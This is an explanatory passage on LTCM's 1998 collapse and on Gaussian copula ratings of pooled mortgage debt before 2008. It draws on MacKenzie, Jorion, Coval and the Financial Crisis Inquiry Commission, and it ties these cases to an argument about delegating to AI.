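LTCM calculated value-at-risk much as the large banks did, but it assumed more risk than the historical data showed. The dollar swap spread had a historical standard deviation of about 12 basis points a year, and LTCM's model used 15. Correlations between its positions had been 0.1 or less over five years, but the partners ran their analyses at about 0.3. They knew that other arbitrageurs held some of the same positions, which would make prices move together even when the underlying assets were unrelated.

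A simple case gives an idea of how much caution this added. Suppose a fund has 13 equally risky positions, which is the number of major positions LTCM held in August 1998, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. If each position has volatility σ, then

portfolio volatility = σ × √(13 × (1 + 12ρ))

At a correlation of 0.1 this is 5.3σ, and at 0.3 it is 7.7σ. Tripling the correlation raises the measured risk by about 45%.

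With these safety factors, the model predicted annual volatility of 14.5% in the fund's value. The actual figure was 11%, and LTCM had told investors to expect 20%. According to the President's Working Group, the fund also maintained that its positions were about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500 index, and almost uncorrelated with it.

The partners supplemented their statistics by testing the portfolio against events too extreme for the model, such as a stock market crash, a Chinese devaluation, an Italian default and the failure of European monetary union. They set aside money for a sudden rise in haircuts and bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default. All these tests began with an outside shock. LTCM assumed that if spreads widened, other arbitrageurs would see a bargain and step in, which would limit the damage.

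### The record

After fees, investors earned 19.9% in the ten months LTCM traded in 1994, 42.8% in 1995, 40.8% in 1996 and a little under 20% in 1997. A dollar invested at the start had grown to nearly $2.90 by the end of 1997. LTCM charged 2% of assets a year and 25% of profits. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (Edwards, 1999) counts these fees among the highest in the industry.

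The steadiness of the returns impressed people even more than their size. *John Meriwether by the numbers* (Muehring, 1996), a profile in Institutional Investor, reported one investor's calculation that the fund had returned 48.3% a year after fees, with a standard deviation of 9.95%. The fund had lost money in six of 31 months. The investor put its Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return per unit of risk, at 4.35, and a manager at the bond firm Pimco said that anyone who could sustain a ratio of 1 was doing well. The 48.3% figure looks too high, since the annual returns in the same article compound to about 37% a year. At that return, the ratio would be about 3.2, which would still have been extraordinary.

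The partners had three reasons to think they were being careful. They had raised the historical figures before using them, the fund was less volatile than even the raised figures implied, and both the implied and actual volatility were well below what investors had agreed to bear. But the 11% figure measured volatility in ordinary months, so it would have been much the same whether the chance of a ruinous month was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

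MacKenzie writes that it is hard to find proof that anyone called LTCM wildly risky before the crisis. Muehring came fairly close in 1996, when he warned that the fund's trades carried "an awesome level of leverage" and that a small dislocation could cause an explosion. A portfolio manager told him that investors had to realise they could lose everything, and added that he would invest his own money.

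### Why the lenders asked so little

Lenders could have limited LTCM's size by asking for more collateral. Margin calls cover only losses that have already occurred. On a derivatives contract, a lender can also demand initial margin to cover what it might lose after a default, while it replaces the contract and prices may be moving fast. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that LTCM had negotiated zero initial margin on some business. A contract with no initial margin requires no capital until it loses money, so the lender sets no limit on how many the fund can hold.

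Regulators told GAO that the partners' credentials had a "halo" effect, which led lenders to skip the usual credit analysis, and that years of prosperity had loosened credit standards. Disclosure was poor partly because the fund could dictate terms, and one LTCM investor complained to Muehring of a "big, big 'trust me' factor". Edwards explains that most hedge fund investors insist on learning a good deal about a manager's holdings, but a manager in great demand may be able to report only performance.

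LTCM also had a commercial reason for secrecy. It avoided using the same firm for both halves of a trade, because anyone who saw both could copy it. A bank therefore often saw only half of a hedged position, and none of the roughly 75 firms on the other side of LTCM's repurchase agreements saw the total. Each did hold collateral against what LTCM currently owed it. The lenders later estimated that a default would have cost some individual firms $300–500 million each, which regulators said would not have bankrupted the major ones. A bank that considered only its own exposure could reasonably think the business was safe.

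LTCM spread its positions around the world, but it was making much the same bet in each market, that unusually wide gaps in price would narrow. GAO found that the lenders apparently shared the fund's belief that these positions were diversified. Their risk models were no help, because they led to the same conclusion as LTCM's.

Regulators assumed that lenders were checking on hedge funds. Bank examiners concentrated on each bank's largest exposures, and LTCM was not among them. Days before officials visited the fund to discuss its imminent failure, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan assured Congress that lenders strongly regulated hedge funds.

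Some firms refused to deal with LTCM because they did not expect it to tell them enough about its strategy. Their refusal shows that a lender could apply its normal standards if it gave up the business. Because enough others were willing to lend, LTCM's own principals, in the words of the President's Working Group, "determined the frontier for safe operation of the fund", using their internal risk models.

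### Giving back $2.7 billion

At the end of 1997, LTCM's principals returned about $2.7 billion to investors, which cut the fund's capital by 36% to $4.8 billion. They apparently kept its positions the same size. The President's Working Group put the fund's year-end leverage at 28 to 1. If the fund had kept the money, the ratio would have been 17 or 18 to 1.

The payout is an example of the third step in the argument from finance to AI delegates, even though the fund bought no extra bonds. Cutting capital by 36% while keeping the same positions raises volatility by 56%. If the fund's volatility was 11% before the payout, it was taking little more than half the risk its investors had accepted, and the payout would have closed most of that gap by raising volatility to about 17%. The model's forecast would have risen from 14.5% to about 23%.

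That inference rests on arithmetic, not testimony, and there are other explanations for the payout. Eric Rosenfeld, one of the partners, agreed with MacKenzie that opportunities had been drying up. A shortage of good trades is a sensible reason for a fund to return money, but not to keep its positions unchanged when it does. The President's Working Group noted a simpler motive, that more leverage meant higher returns and fees on each dollar of capital. The low measured risk made acting on that motive look prudent, though it didn't create the motive.

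The payout left the fund with much less capital to absorb its losses in 1998. The original owners' stake fell from $4.8 billion in January to $400 million at the rescue in September, a loss of $4.4 billion. If the fund had started with $7.5 billion, the same loss would have left it with about $3.1 billion. It would probably have lost less, since part of the September loss came from other firms' fear that LTCM was about to fail.

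### August and September 1998

By the end of July the fund was down about 15% for the year, to $4.1 billion. Russia defaulted on 17 August, and investors everywhere moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, which were often the ones LTCM had sold short. On 21 August it lost $550 million in a day. Over the month it lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital, which left $2.3 billion of capital against $125 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of about 54 to 1.

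Many of LTCM's trades still made sense. Royal Dutch and its sister company Shell split the income of a single group in a fixed ratio, and LTCM had bet that Royal Dutch shares, which stood about 8% too high against Shell's, would fall back into line. During the crisis the premium rose above 17%, which made the bet more attractive to anyone with cash, and by the spring of 2001 it had disappeared. MacKenzie adds that at the end of August LTCM was using only $2.1 billion of its roughly $4 billion in working capital, which included a credit line, so it did not seem close to bankruptcy.

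On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the August loss and invited them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes. Assets began to fall in price just because LTCM was thought to own them. Hurricane bonds, which pass the risk of storm damage from insurers to investors, dropped 20% that day even though the risk of hurricanes had not increased.

Some of the fund's worst losses came from five-year options on share indexes, which it had sold in large numbers. When the price of such an option rises, the seller must hand over collateral to the buyer. The options hardly traded, so nobody knew their exact price. The banks that had bought them had a reason to choose a high one, because if LTCM failed they would lose the protection but keep the collateral. Unfavourable valuations of this kind cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

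On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and urged the firms to find the least disruptive solution, but no public money went in. The firms wanted to avoid a default that LTCM estimated would cost its 17 largest counterparties between $3 billion and $5 billion in total, not counting losses from any further panic. They wound the portfolio down gradually, finishing in December 1999.

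### Choosing positions and measuring them with the same data

In *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) concluded from public information that LTCM had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short price history and concentrated its bets. He also argued that LTCM made a subtler mistake by using the same covariance matrix both to find the positions that offered the most profit for the least risk and to measure how risky those positions were. A covariance matrix is a table of estimates of how much each asset's price varies and how closely each pair moves together. Despite his criticism of LTCM, Jorion later defended VaR capital charges against the claim that they had made the 1998 crisis worse.

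This makes the measure too low even if the estimates are right on average. Take twenty pairs of bonds, each bond with a volatility of 1%. In each pair the fund buys one bond and sells the other, so the volatility of the combined position is

1% × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two bonds. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.95 for every pair, which gives a volatility of 0.32%. With only a few years of data the estimates will scatter, and some pairs will come out at 0.92 and others at 0.98. A pair estimated at 0.98 appears to have a volatility of only 0.20%. An optimiser looking for low risk will pick that pair and take a large position in it. If the fund then consults the same table to see how risky the position is, the answer is again 0.20%. Under a fixed risk limit, the position ends up 58% larger than it should be. A second set of data would on average expose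 the mistake, but the first set cannot.

The short history makes the problem worse. If the correlation falls to 0.80 in a crisis, the pair's volatility rises to 0.63%, more than three times the measured figure. A convergence fund's risk rises when the two halves of each trade become less correlated, and also when separate trades become more correlated.

According to Jorion, this approach also led LTCM to positions that looked like arbitrage in recent data but were bets against extreme events, much like selling options. An option seller collects a small premium in most periods and occasionally pays out a large sum. If the data contain no such payout, the premium looks like riskless profit. Some of LTCM's positions were actual options. In 1997 it sold large quantities of five-year options on the S&P 500, which were priced as if the index's volatility would be 20% or more, although that volatility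 had been between 10% and 13% for several years.

MacKenzie's interviews suggest that LTCM did not leave the choice of trades to an optimiser. Meriwether would not put on a trade until he was satisfied he knew why the price discrepancy existed, and he rated knowledge of a market's institutions above mathematics. But traders who choose by hand also favour trades that have behaved well recently, so the bias would remain, perhaps in a weaker form. LTCM's safety factor might not have corrected it either. Raising a volatility estimate from 12 to 15 increases it by 25%, less than half the increase that the bond pairs in the example needed.

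### Imitation and the superportfolio

LTCM was an outlier among hedge funds. It had nearly four times the assets of the next largest, and most funds that reported to regulators had leverage below 2 to 1. Its case still has lessons for others, because the President's Working Group found the same weaknesses in risk management at other firms, many of which had the same trades.

MacKenzie thinks imitation of LTCM turned a bad summer into a disaster. The fund's success drew in competitors, whose managers asked why they couldn't make $2 billion a year as well. One new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors LTCM had turned away. By 1998 banks and hedge funds together held much of what LTCM held, and MacKenzie calls this shared set of positions a "superportfolio". When some of its owners sold, the others lost money and had to sell too.

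The copying extended to the models. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie that less experienced firms would see Meriwether's group buying a bond that their own models rated as only slightly cheap. They then adjusted their models until the bond looked as cheap as Meriwether evidently believed it was. A model tuned this way is not an independent check, so a lender who found several firms' models in agreement would have learned less than it seemed.

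The selling began before Russia's default. On 7 July Salomon announced the closure of its US arbitrage desk, which was losing money. Another department sold off the desk's positions, and it sold fast because it was not accountable for the resulting losses. In Britain, managers at a large bank with little experience of arbitrage disliked the swings in value of a trade that LTCM and Salomon also held, so the bank abandoned it. One trader told MacKenzie that managers at some investment banks closed positions simply because a desk had reached its risk limit. This is only testimony, but it concerns desk limits, which Jorion's calculations about regulatory capital did not cover.

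MacKenzie tests his explanation against the more common one, a general flight to safe assets. A flight to safety should widen swap spreads everywhere. If owners of the superportfolio were being forced to close their positions, spreads should have widened most where LTCM and its imitators had bet on narrowing, and least where they had bet on widening. He compares average spreads in June and July 1998 with those in September.

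| Country | LTCM's position | Rise in swap spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Loses if the spread widens | 40 |
| United States | Loses if the spread widens | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral | 7 |
| France | Gains if the spread widens | 6 |

The volatility implied by five-year options also rose more on the five share indexes where LTCM had sold them, by between 7.1 and 9.5 percentage points, than on Japan's Nikkei, where it had not and the rise was 4.7 points. MacKenzie had price data for nine of the fund's 13 major positions, and all nine moved as the superportfolio explanation predicts. A flight to safety alone does not explain five of those moves.

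These are good tests, but they can't distinguish sales by imitators from deliberate moves against LTCM. By September other firms were pricing and trading against the fund, and MacKenzie accepts that this would have left the same pattern in prices. His figures come from JWM Partners, the successor fund that Meriwether ran, whose managers would naturally prefer an explanation based on other people's selling. He also points to September 2001, when the terrorist attacks set off another flight to safety and JWM Partners broke even with a broadly similar portfolio. Arbitrageurs by then had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades, which supports his explanation. But JWM Partners also had much smaller positions and lower leverage than LTCM, so the comparison supports the critics of leverage almost as well.

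Five years of price history misled LTCM because other firms had since imitated it, and much of that history came from a time when fewer firms had the same trades. The partners allowed for crowding when they raised their assumed correlations to 0.3, but in the crisis the correlations reached about 0.7.

Even that jump accounts for only part of the loss. The model's forecast of 14.5% a year is about 4.2% a month, or about 6.5% after allowing for the payout. A correlation of 0.7 among 13 equal positions would raise that to about 9.4%, but LTCM lost 44% in August. The individual positions must therefore also have moved several times further than the model allowed, so an accurate forecast of the correlations would not have saved the fund. The losses were also unevenly spread, with index options and swap spreads accounting for about two-thirds of them.

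### Whether a model its users doubt can still justify leverage

MacKenzie rejects the popular story that LTCM had blind faith in its models. Several partners had built the models themselves and knew where they were weak. Many of the price discrepancies, like the one between Royal Dutch and Shell, were visible without sophisticated mathematics. Rosenfeld recalled that at Salomon he had priced bond options with much simpler models than he had used as an academic, and he didn't think the simplification mattered.

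This is convincing about the models that found and priced trades, where an error costs money on one trade. But the partners used the risk model to judge how much capital the whole fund needed, and they expressed their doubts about it by adjusting its inputs. In the example with 13 positions, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 means that the fund must hold positions about 31% smaller for the same measured risk. That gives up real profit, but the doubt restrained the fund no further, because the partners still accepted whatever leverage the adjusted figure allowed.

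Scepticism of this kind can even increase confidence. A safety margin that nobody has needed for four years starts to look wasteful, and managers who have allowed for their model's faults can answer anyone who points them out. So the partners could sincerely think of themselves as conservative while running a fund that a 4% fall in its assets would wipe out.

The risk model didn't create the appetite for leverage. Arbitrage profits are tiny without borrowing, and Meriwether had borrowed heavily at Salomon long before LTCM existed. The big investment banks had similar ratios of assets to capital even though they lacked LTCM's returns, but their assets were less volatile, according to the SEC. A former colleague told Muehring that once Meriwether was comfortable with a risk, he liked to trade in a very big way. The risk model and the fund's record could make the partners comfortable. After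 1998 Meriwether ran a broadly similar strategy at JWM Partners with less leverage, so the strategy hadn't required as much as LTCM used.

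## The Gaussian copula and the rating of pooled debt before 2008

LTCM's partners built their own risk model, knew its faults and raised its inputs as a precaution. In the following decade, many investors in pooled mortgage debt relied on credit ratings instead of running a model of their own. A credit rating compresses somebody else's estimate of default risk into a few letters, the best being AAA. By mid-2007 there were 37,000 AAA-rated issues of pooled debt in the United States, according to Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*. About 60% of such products worldwide had the top rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. Most of the underlying loans were far less safe than that, and the high ratings came from the way banks divided up the losses.

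### Pools, tranches and tranches of tranches

To make safe securities out of risky loans, a bank pools the loans and sells claims on the pool in tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order, starting with the most junior. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds survive, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time and the senior tranche only 1%. With a third bond and a third tranche, the chances of failure from junior to senior are 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims that are safer than any of the bonds.

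The junior tranche is hard to sell, but the bank can use the same method again. It pools the junior tranche, which fails 19% of the time, with an identical one from another pair of bonds and issues two new tranches. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches do, which happens 3.6% of the time. It looks safer than the original bonds, even though it is made entirely from the riskiest parts of two pools.

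Wall Street banks pooled home loans and sold tranches known as mortgage-backed securities, but struggled to find buyers for those with middling ratings such as BBB. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the final report by the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference that nobody had stepped up to buy them, "so we created the investor." That investor was the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the kind of pool that UBS's traders assembled. It bought BBB and similar tranches from many mortgage pools and issued its own tranches, most of which the rating agencies graded AAA. Some CDOs, which bankers called CDO-squared, bought mainly the tranches of other CDOs.

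All these gains in safety depend on the defaults being at least partly independent. If the two bonds in the first example always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, as often as each bond. An agency can rate a single company's bond without considering correlation, but to rate a tranche it needs to estimate how correlated the defaults in the pool are.

### Li's proposal

The method that the industry adopted had two main sources. Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (2013), trace it to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked out between 1987 and 1991 how losses on a large pool of company loans behave when the companies' fortunes move together. J.P. Morgan used the same mathematical structure in CreditMetrics, its 1997 software for measuring credit risk. Both models covered a single period, such as a year, and gave the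 chance that a company would default within that period, but not when.

The statistician David X. Li modelled the timing of company defaults in *On Default Correlation* (Li 1999), a working paper he first drafted in September 1999 and revised in April 2000. The paper treats a company's default much as an actuary treats a person's death. Actuaries had recently been studying married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. They linked the spouses' life tables with a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. Li used a copula to link the defaults of companies in the same way.

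1. Use the market price of each company's debt to estimate the chance that it will default by any given date.
2. Convert each of those chances into a point on a normal curve.
3. Assume that the converted values for all the companies follow a joint normal distribution with stated correlations.
4. Draw many sets of values from that distribution, convert them back into default dates, and average what the contract would pay.

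Step 3 is the Gaussian copula. Li acknowledged that the problem of joining the separate default curves "has no unique solution", since many different joint distributions fit the same individual curves. He chose the Gaussian copula partly because, as he showed, CreditMetrics was already using it without calling it a copula.

In one of Li's examples, a contract pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, even though each company's default risk is the same in both cases. The paper does not deal with mortgages. *The Valuation of Basket Credit Derivatives* (Li, 2000), which Li presented in Toronto at the end of 2000, lists small baskets of credits and pools of bonds and loans as the method's applications.

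### One shared factor and a large pool

A pool of 100 borrowers has 4,950 pairs, and nobody could estimate a separate correlation for each. The usual simplification was to assume that borrowers are correlated only because they all depend on one shared factor, M, which one can think of as the state of the economy. Each borrower i then has a score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × e

Here e is the borrower's own luck, M and e are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. The borrower defaults if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of default and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. If p is 5%, the threshold is −1.645. The two weights keep each borrower's chance of default at p whatever the value of ρ.

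Now hold M fixed. The borrowers' defaults are then independent, and each has a probability of

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1−ρ))

In a very large pool individual luck averages out, so this is also the share of borrowers who default. That share exceeds some level x only if M is bad enough, and solving for M gives Vasicek's result:

chance that more than a share x defaults = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

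The table applies the formula to a pool in which p is 5%.

| ρ | Chance that more than 5% default | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.10 | 39% | 1 in 270 |
| 0.20 | 35% | 1 in 43 |
| 0.30 | 31% | 1 in 23 |

Suppose a senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the borrowers default. Raising the correlation ρ from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss about 200 times as likely, even though the expected number of defaults stays the same. At the lower correlation, the tranche loses money only if M falls below −3.69, while at the higher one it does so if M falls below −1.99. Higher correlation makes years with very few defaults more common, as well as years with very many, so it shifts some expected losses from the junior tranche to the senior one and leaves the junior tranche's holders slightly better off.

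Coval and colleagues list default rates that the agency Fitch derived from historical data, which work out at about 0.1% over five years for AAA bonds and 3.7% for BBB−, the lowest investment grade. If the loans in the example run for five years, the tranche qualifies for AAA when ρ is 0.05 but only for BBB− when ρ is 0.20. To award the right grade, an agency must know which of these two low correlations is closer to the truth, but it has little data to go on because joint defaults are rare. Modellers in the late 1990s often used the correlation between companies' share prices instead, which had no theoretical justification according to a textbook of the period.

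Even the right ρ would not have fixed the model's treatment of joint extremes. If two borrowers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and one borrower suffers a 1-in-20 bad outcome, the chance that the other does too is 24%. For a 1-in-100 outcome the chance is 13%, for 1 in 1,000 it is 5%, and it approaches zero as outcomes become more extreme. Statisticians call this property of the Gaussian copula a lack of tail dependence. In the model, the worst events are nearly independent, whereas LTCM's positions became much more correlated in its worst months.

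Other copulas, such as one built on the t distribution (a bell curve with fatter tails), behave differently. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (the setting that governs how fat the tails are), the three chances are 34%, 29% and 26%, and the figure never falls below about 25%. The choice between the Gaussian and t copulas matters a great deal for a senior tranche, which is exposed only to joint extremes, but little for a junior tranche, which a few ordinary defaults can ruin.

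Coval and colleagues add that an AAA tranche and an AAA company bond can have the same chance of default but carry different risks. The company may fail in an otherwise good year because of a bad product or a fraud, while the tranche fails when the whole economy is doing badly and its owner can least afford the loss. Investors should therefore have demanded a much higher return for holding the tranche.

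### How re-pooling magnifies a small error

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to study re-pooling. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, which would earn it a rating just below investment grade. The senior tranche made up 88% of each pool and earned AAA, while the mezzanine tranche (the one between senior and junior) earned BBB−. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided it into tranches. Under the same assumptions, including no correlation between pools, the new pool's mezzanine and senior tranches both earned AAA.

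They argue that errors too small to change a bond's rating can drastically change the rating of a tranche made this way. The large-pool formula gives an idea of the scale. Suppose there are 100 large pools, with p still at 5%, and each has a thin mezzanine tranche that fails if more than 12% of the borrowers default. A bank combines the 100 mezzanine tranches and sells a top tranche that loses money only if more than ten of them fail.

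| Assumption | Chance that one mezzanine tranche fails | Chance that the new top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.05, pools independent of each other | 1 in 79 | 1 in 14 million |
| ρ = 0.20, pools independent of each other | 1 in 11 | 1 in 3 |
| ρ = 0.05, all pools share the same M | 1 in 79 | 1 in 79 |

In the second row, about nine of the 100 mezzanine tranches fail on average, so it is not unusual for more than ten to fail. An error in ρ that makes each mezzanine tranche seven times as risky therefore makes a seemingly impossible loss likely.

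The third row is more relevant to mortgages. Individual luck has already averaged out within each pool, so whether a mezzanine tranche fails depends only on M. If every pool has the same M, identical mezzanine tranches fail together, and combining a hundred of them provides no protection. A CDO made from American mortgage tranches was safe only to the extent that house prices in different parts of the country had separate causes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the bankers and agencies had expected good loans in one region to make up for losses in another.

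### What an AAA rating allowed

A rating is an opinion about default, but laws and contracts used ratings to limit what investors could buy. Many investment managers could buy little or nothing rated below investment grade. The economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that foreign demand for safe assets had created an "irresistible profit opportunity" for American finance to bundle riskier assets and sell the senior tranches. Once a CDO had repackaged BBB securities into mostly AAA tranches, investors who could not have bought the original securities were allowed to own the new ones.

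A tranche's rating also determined how much capital a bank needed to hold against it. Suppose the rules require $8 of capital for every $100 of BBB tranches and $1.60 for every $100 of AAA tranches. With $80 million of capital, a bank may hold $1 billion of BBB tranches or $5 billion of AAA tranches, and its leverage on the position rises from 12.5 to 1 to 62.5 to 1. This is the permission effect again, with the rating in place of measured volatility. Under a VaR limit, a desk has to wait for markets to calm down before it gets a larger allowance, whereas a bank could get one under the rating rules by repackaging debt it already held.

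Bankers understood this and exploited it. In *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) quote someone they interviewed a year before the crisis, who described the "game" as creating highly rated tranches that paid significantly more than bonds with the same rating. Two other interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still give a CDO large AAA tranches. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three main rating agencies, let anyone download its rating software, CDO Evaluator, so a bank could check a CDO's ratings in advance. A high yield usually means that other investors think a security is risky. Bankers were therefore using the programs to find the securities whose risk the rating model understated most. Jorion identified the same bias in LTCM's method, but here bankers pursued it on purpose.

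Large financial firms often kept the tranches that looked safest. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS held large amounts of super-senior tranches. The insurer AIG took on the same risk by selling credit default swaps, which were promises to cover any losses on CDO tranches in return for regular payments. Tranches covered by AIG appeared to carry almost no risk for the buyer, which made them easier to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, some of the highest leverage in the system came from Merrill, Citigroup and AIG holding AAA and super-senior tranches with little or no capital behind them.

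MacKenzie and Spears cite estimates that CDOs made from mortgage-backed and similar securities cost Citigroup $34 billion, AIG $33 billion and Merrill $26 billion. In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG, which could not meet its counterparties' demands for collateral. The commission concluded that these firms "had believed their own models". That belief explains the tranches they kept better than the ones they created, because bankers, managers and agencies all earned fees on the volume of CDOs sold, whether or not they believed in them.

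### The modellers who distrusted the formula

Some of the people who helped to develop the Gaussian copula were critical of it before the crisis. Li told the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that the most dangerous part was "when people believe everything coming out of it" (reprinted in Columbia Business School's *The Quantitative Revolution and the Crisis*, 2009). MacKenzie and Spears conducted 114 interviews, of which eight were with modellers, or "quants", before the summer of 2007. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were negative, including three who had helped to develop it. The fifth, a young quant at a hedge fund, liked its speed and convenience but conceded that it "doesn't have fat tails", and was experimenting with a t distribution instead.

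One complaint was that the model did not fit market prices. All the tranches of one pool should imply the same ρ, because ρ describes the borrowers rather than the tranche, but traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the mezzanine ones. They called this pattern the correlation skew. Quants also objected that the model lacked the foundation of option-pricing theory, and one called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation". In option-pricing theory, the price of an option equals the cost of a portfolio that reproduces its payoff, whereas a copula price was right mainly because everybody else was using the same model with similar inputs.

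Eight interviews are a small sample, and the quants may have been reacting to an episode in May 2005. Many hedge funds had sold protection on the lowest tranches of standardised corporate pools and hedged by buying protection on the mezzanine tranches. The hedge worked for changes that affected all the companies in a pool. Then S&P cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. A shock like this, to only a few companies, threatens the lowest tranche but hardly affects the mezzanine one. Funds rushed to close their positions and made one another's losses worse. On some days no correlation in the standard model matched market prices, but the industry kept using the model. Still, the quants' criticisms predate the mortgage crisis, so they were not based on hindsight about it.

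They continued to use a model they disliked mainly because of accounting. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 and the model values it at 95. If the bank can book the whole profit of 5 immediately, it counts towards the trader's bonus this year. Otherwise the trader gets credit for 0.5 a year, and will probably have left long before the ten years are up. After the collapse of Enron, which had booked future profits freely, auditors became stricter and wanted the inputs to be observable in a market and the deal to be properly hedged.

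The Gaussian copula met both tests because it was the standard. From 2003 banks traded tranches of standardised corporate pools, and they could run the model backwards from the tranche prices to obtain a correlation that auditors accepted as observed. Risk controllers used the same model to judge whether a trade was hedged. A bank could also send its valuations of sample deals to a monthly service called Totem, which showed how close they were to other banks' valuations. A close match satisfied the finance department, and the easiest way to get one was to use the same model as everyone else.

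One quant explained why a better model would have been a liability. If he invented one and hedged with it, his hedges would look wrong to everyone still pricing with the copula. He could lose money for years and be proved right only after he had left. In his view, a model in an investment bank is "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). Even J.P. Morgan, whose quants designed the version that became standard, began using it for its own valuations a year later, because everybody else had.

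The quants did not trust the model, but their banks relied on it because auditors, controllers and bonus rules required a number that other firms would recognise. Trust, the second step of the argument, therefore has to mean an institution's reliance on a model, even if the people who work with it have doubts. LTCM's partners could act on their doubts by raising an assumed correlation, but a bank quant who did that would have departed from the market standard and might have cost colleagues their bonuses.

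### Corporate debt and mortgage debt

*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), which Wired introduced as the story of "the formula that killed Wall Street", predicted that Li's copula would go down in history as instrumental in the losses. MacKenzie and Spears think this blames the wrong model and the wrong people. The quants they interviewed worked mostly on CDOs made from corporate debt. These lost money in the crisis, sometimes a billion dollars at one bank, but it takes losses of something like $20–50 billion to destroy a global bank. Losses on that scale came from mortgage CDOs, which usually belonged to other departments. One quant described them as "either less quanted or not quanted at all".

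Banks had in effect left the analysis of mortgage CDOs to the rating agencies. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed them which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had used no model apart from the agencies'. Wing Chau, another CDO manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the consistency of the ratings had "lulled" him and many investors into a sense of comfort. Their trust came from a good record, as the argument's second step requires, but the record was the agencies' rather than that of any formula the investors had examined.

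The agencies used Gaussian models, but mostly the older single-period ones. S&P adopted a full copula of Li's type only in December 2005, and Fitch analysed a multi-year CDO by running its single-period model once for each year. The more serious problem was how they applied the models to mortgages. One group at an agency rated the mortgage-backed securities, and another group then rated the CDO that held them, using much the same techniques as for corporate debt. When S&P introduced CDO Evaluator in 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit), the same as it assumed between two companies in the same industry.

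A company has many risks of its own, such as bad managers or a failed product. A security backed by thousands of mortgages has very few, because differences between individual borrowers average out, so two such securities should be much more correlated than two companies. A correlation of 0.3 may have been sensible for companies but far too low for mortgage tranches. The example with 100 mezzanine tranches shows how much safety can depend on that difference in correlation.

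Goldman Sachs was a partial exception. It estimated default probabilities and correlations for mortgage CDOs from market prices instead of historical defaults. Late in 2006, as conditions worsened, it began to get out of subprime mortgages. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that the method may partly explain the timing, but this is only a hypothesis because lawsuits against Goldman prevented them from interviewing those involved.

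### The downgrades

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets, and 14% of those it had originally rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 were downgraded to junk.

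On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or placed under review more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes the results of one manager, Maxim Group, as typical of the industry. Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs defaulted on interest payments, even on bonds originally rated AAA. The other six were downgraded to junk, including all their original AAA tranches.

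Distinguishing downgrades from defaults helps to show where the mistake was. A table from MacKenzie in Columbia Business School's report compares the three-year default rates S&P assumed in June 2006 with the actual defaults by July 2009 among subprime mortgage-backed securities issued between 2005 and 2007.

| Original rating | Default rate S&P assumed | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
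| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

By that date hardly any of the AAA mortgage-backed securities had defaulted, even though the agencies had downgraded many of them. Most of the defaults were in the lower-rated tranches that CDOs had been buying.

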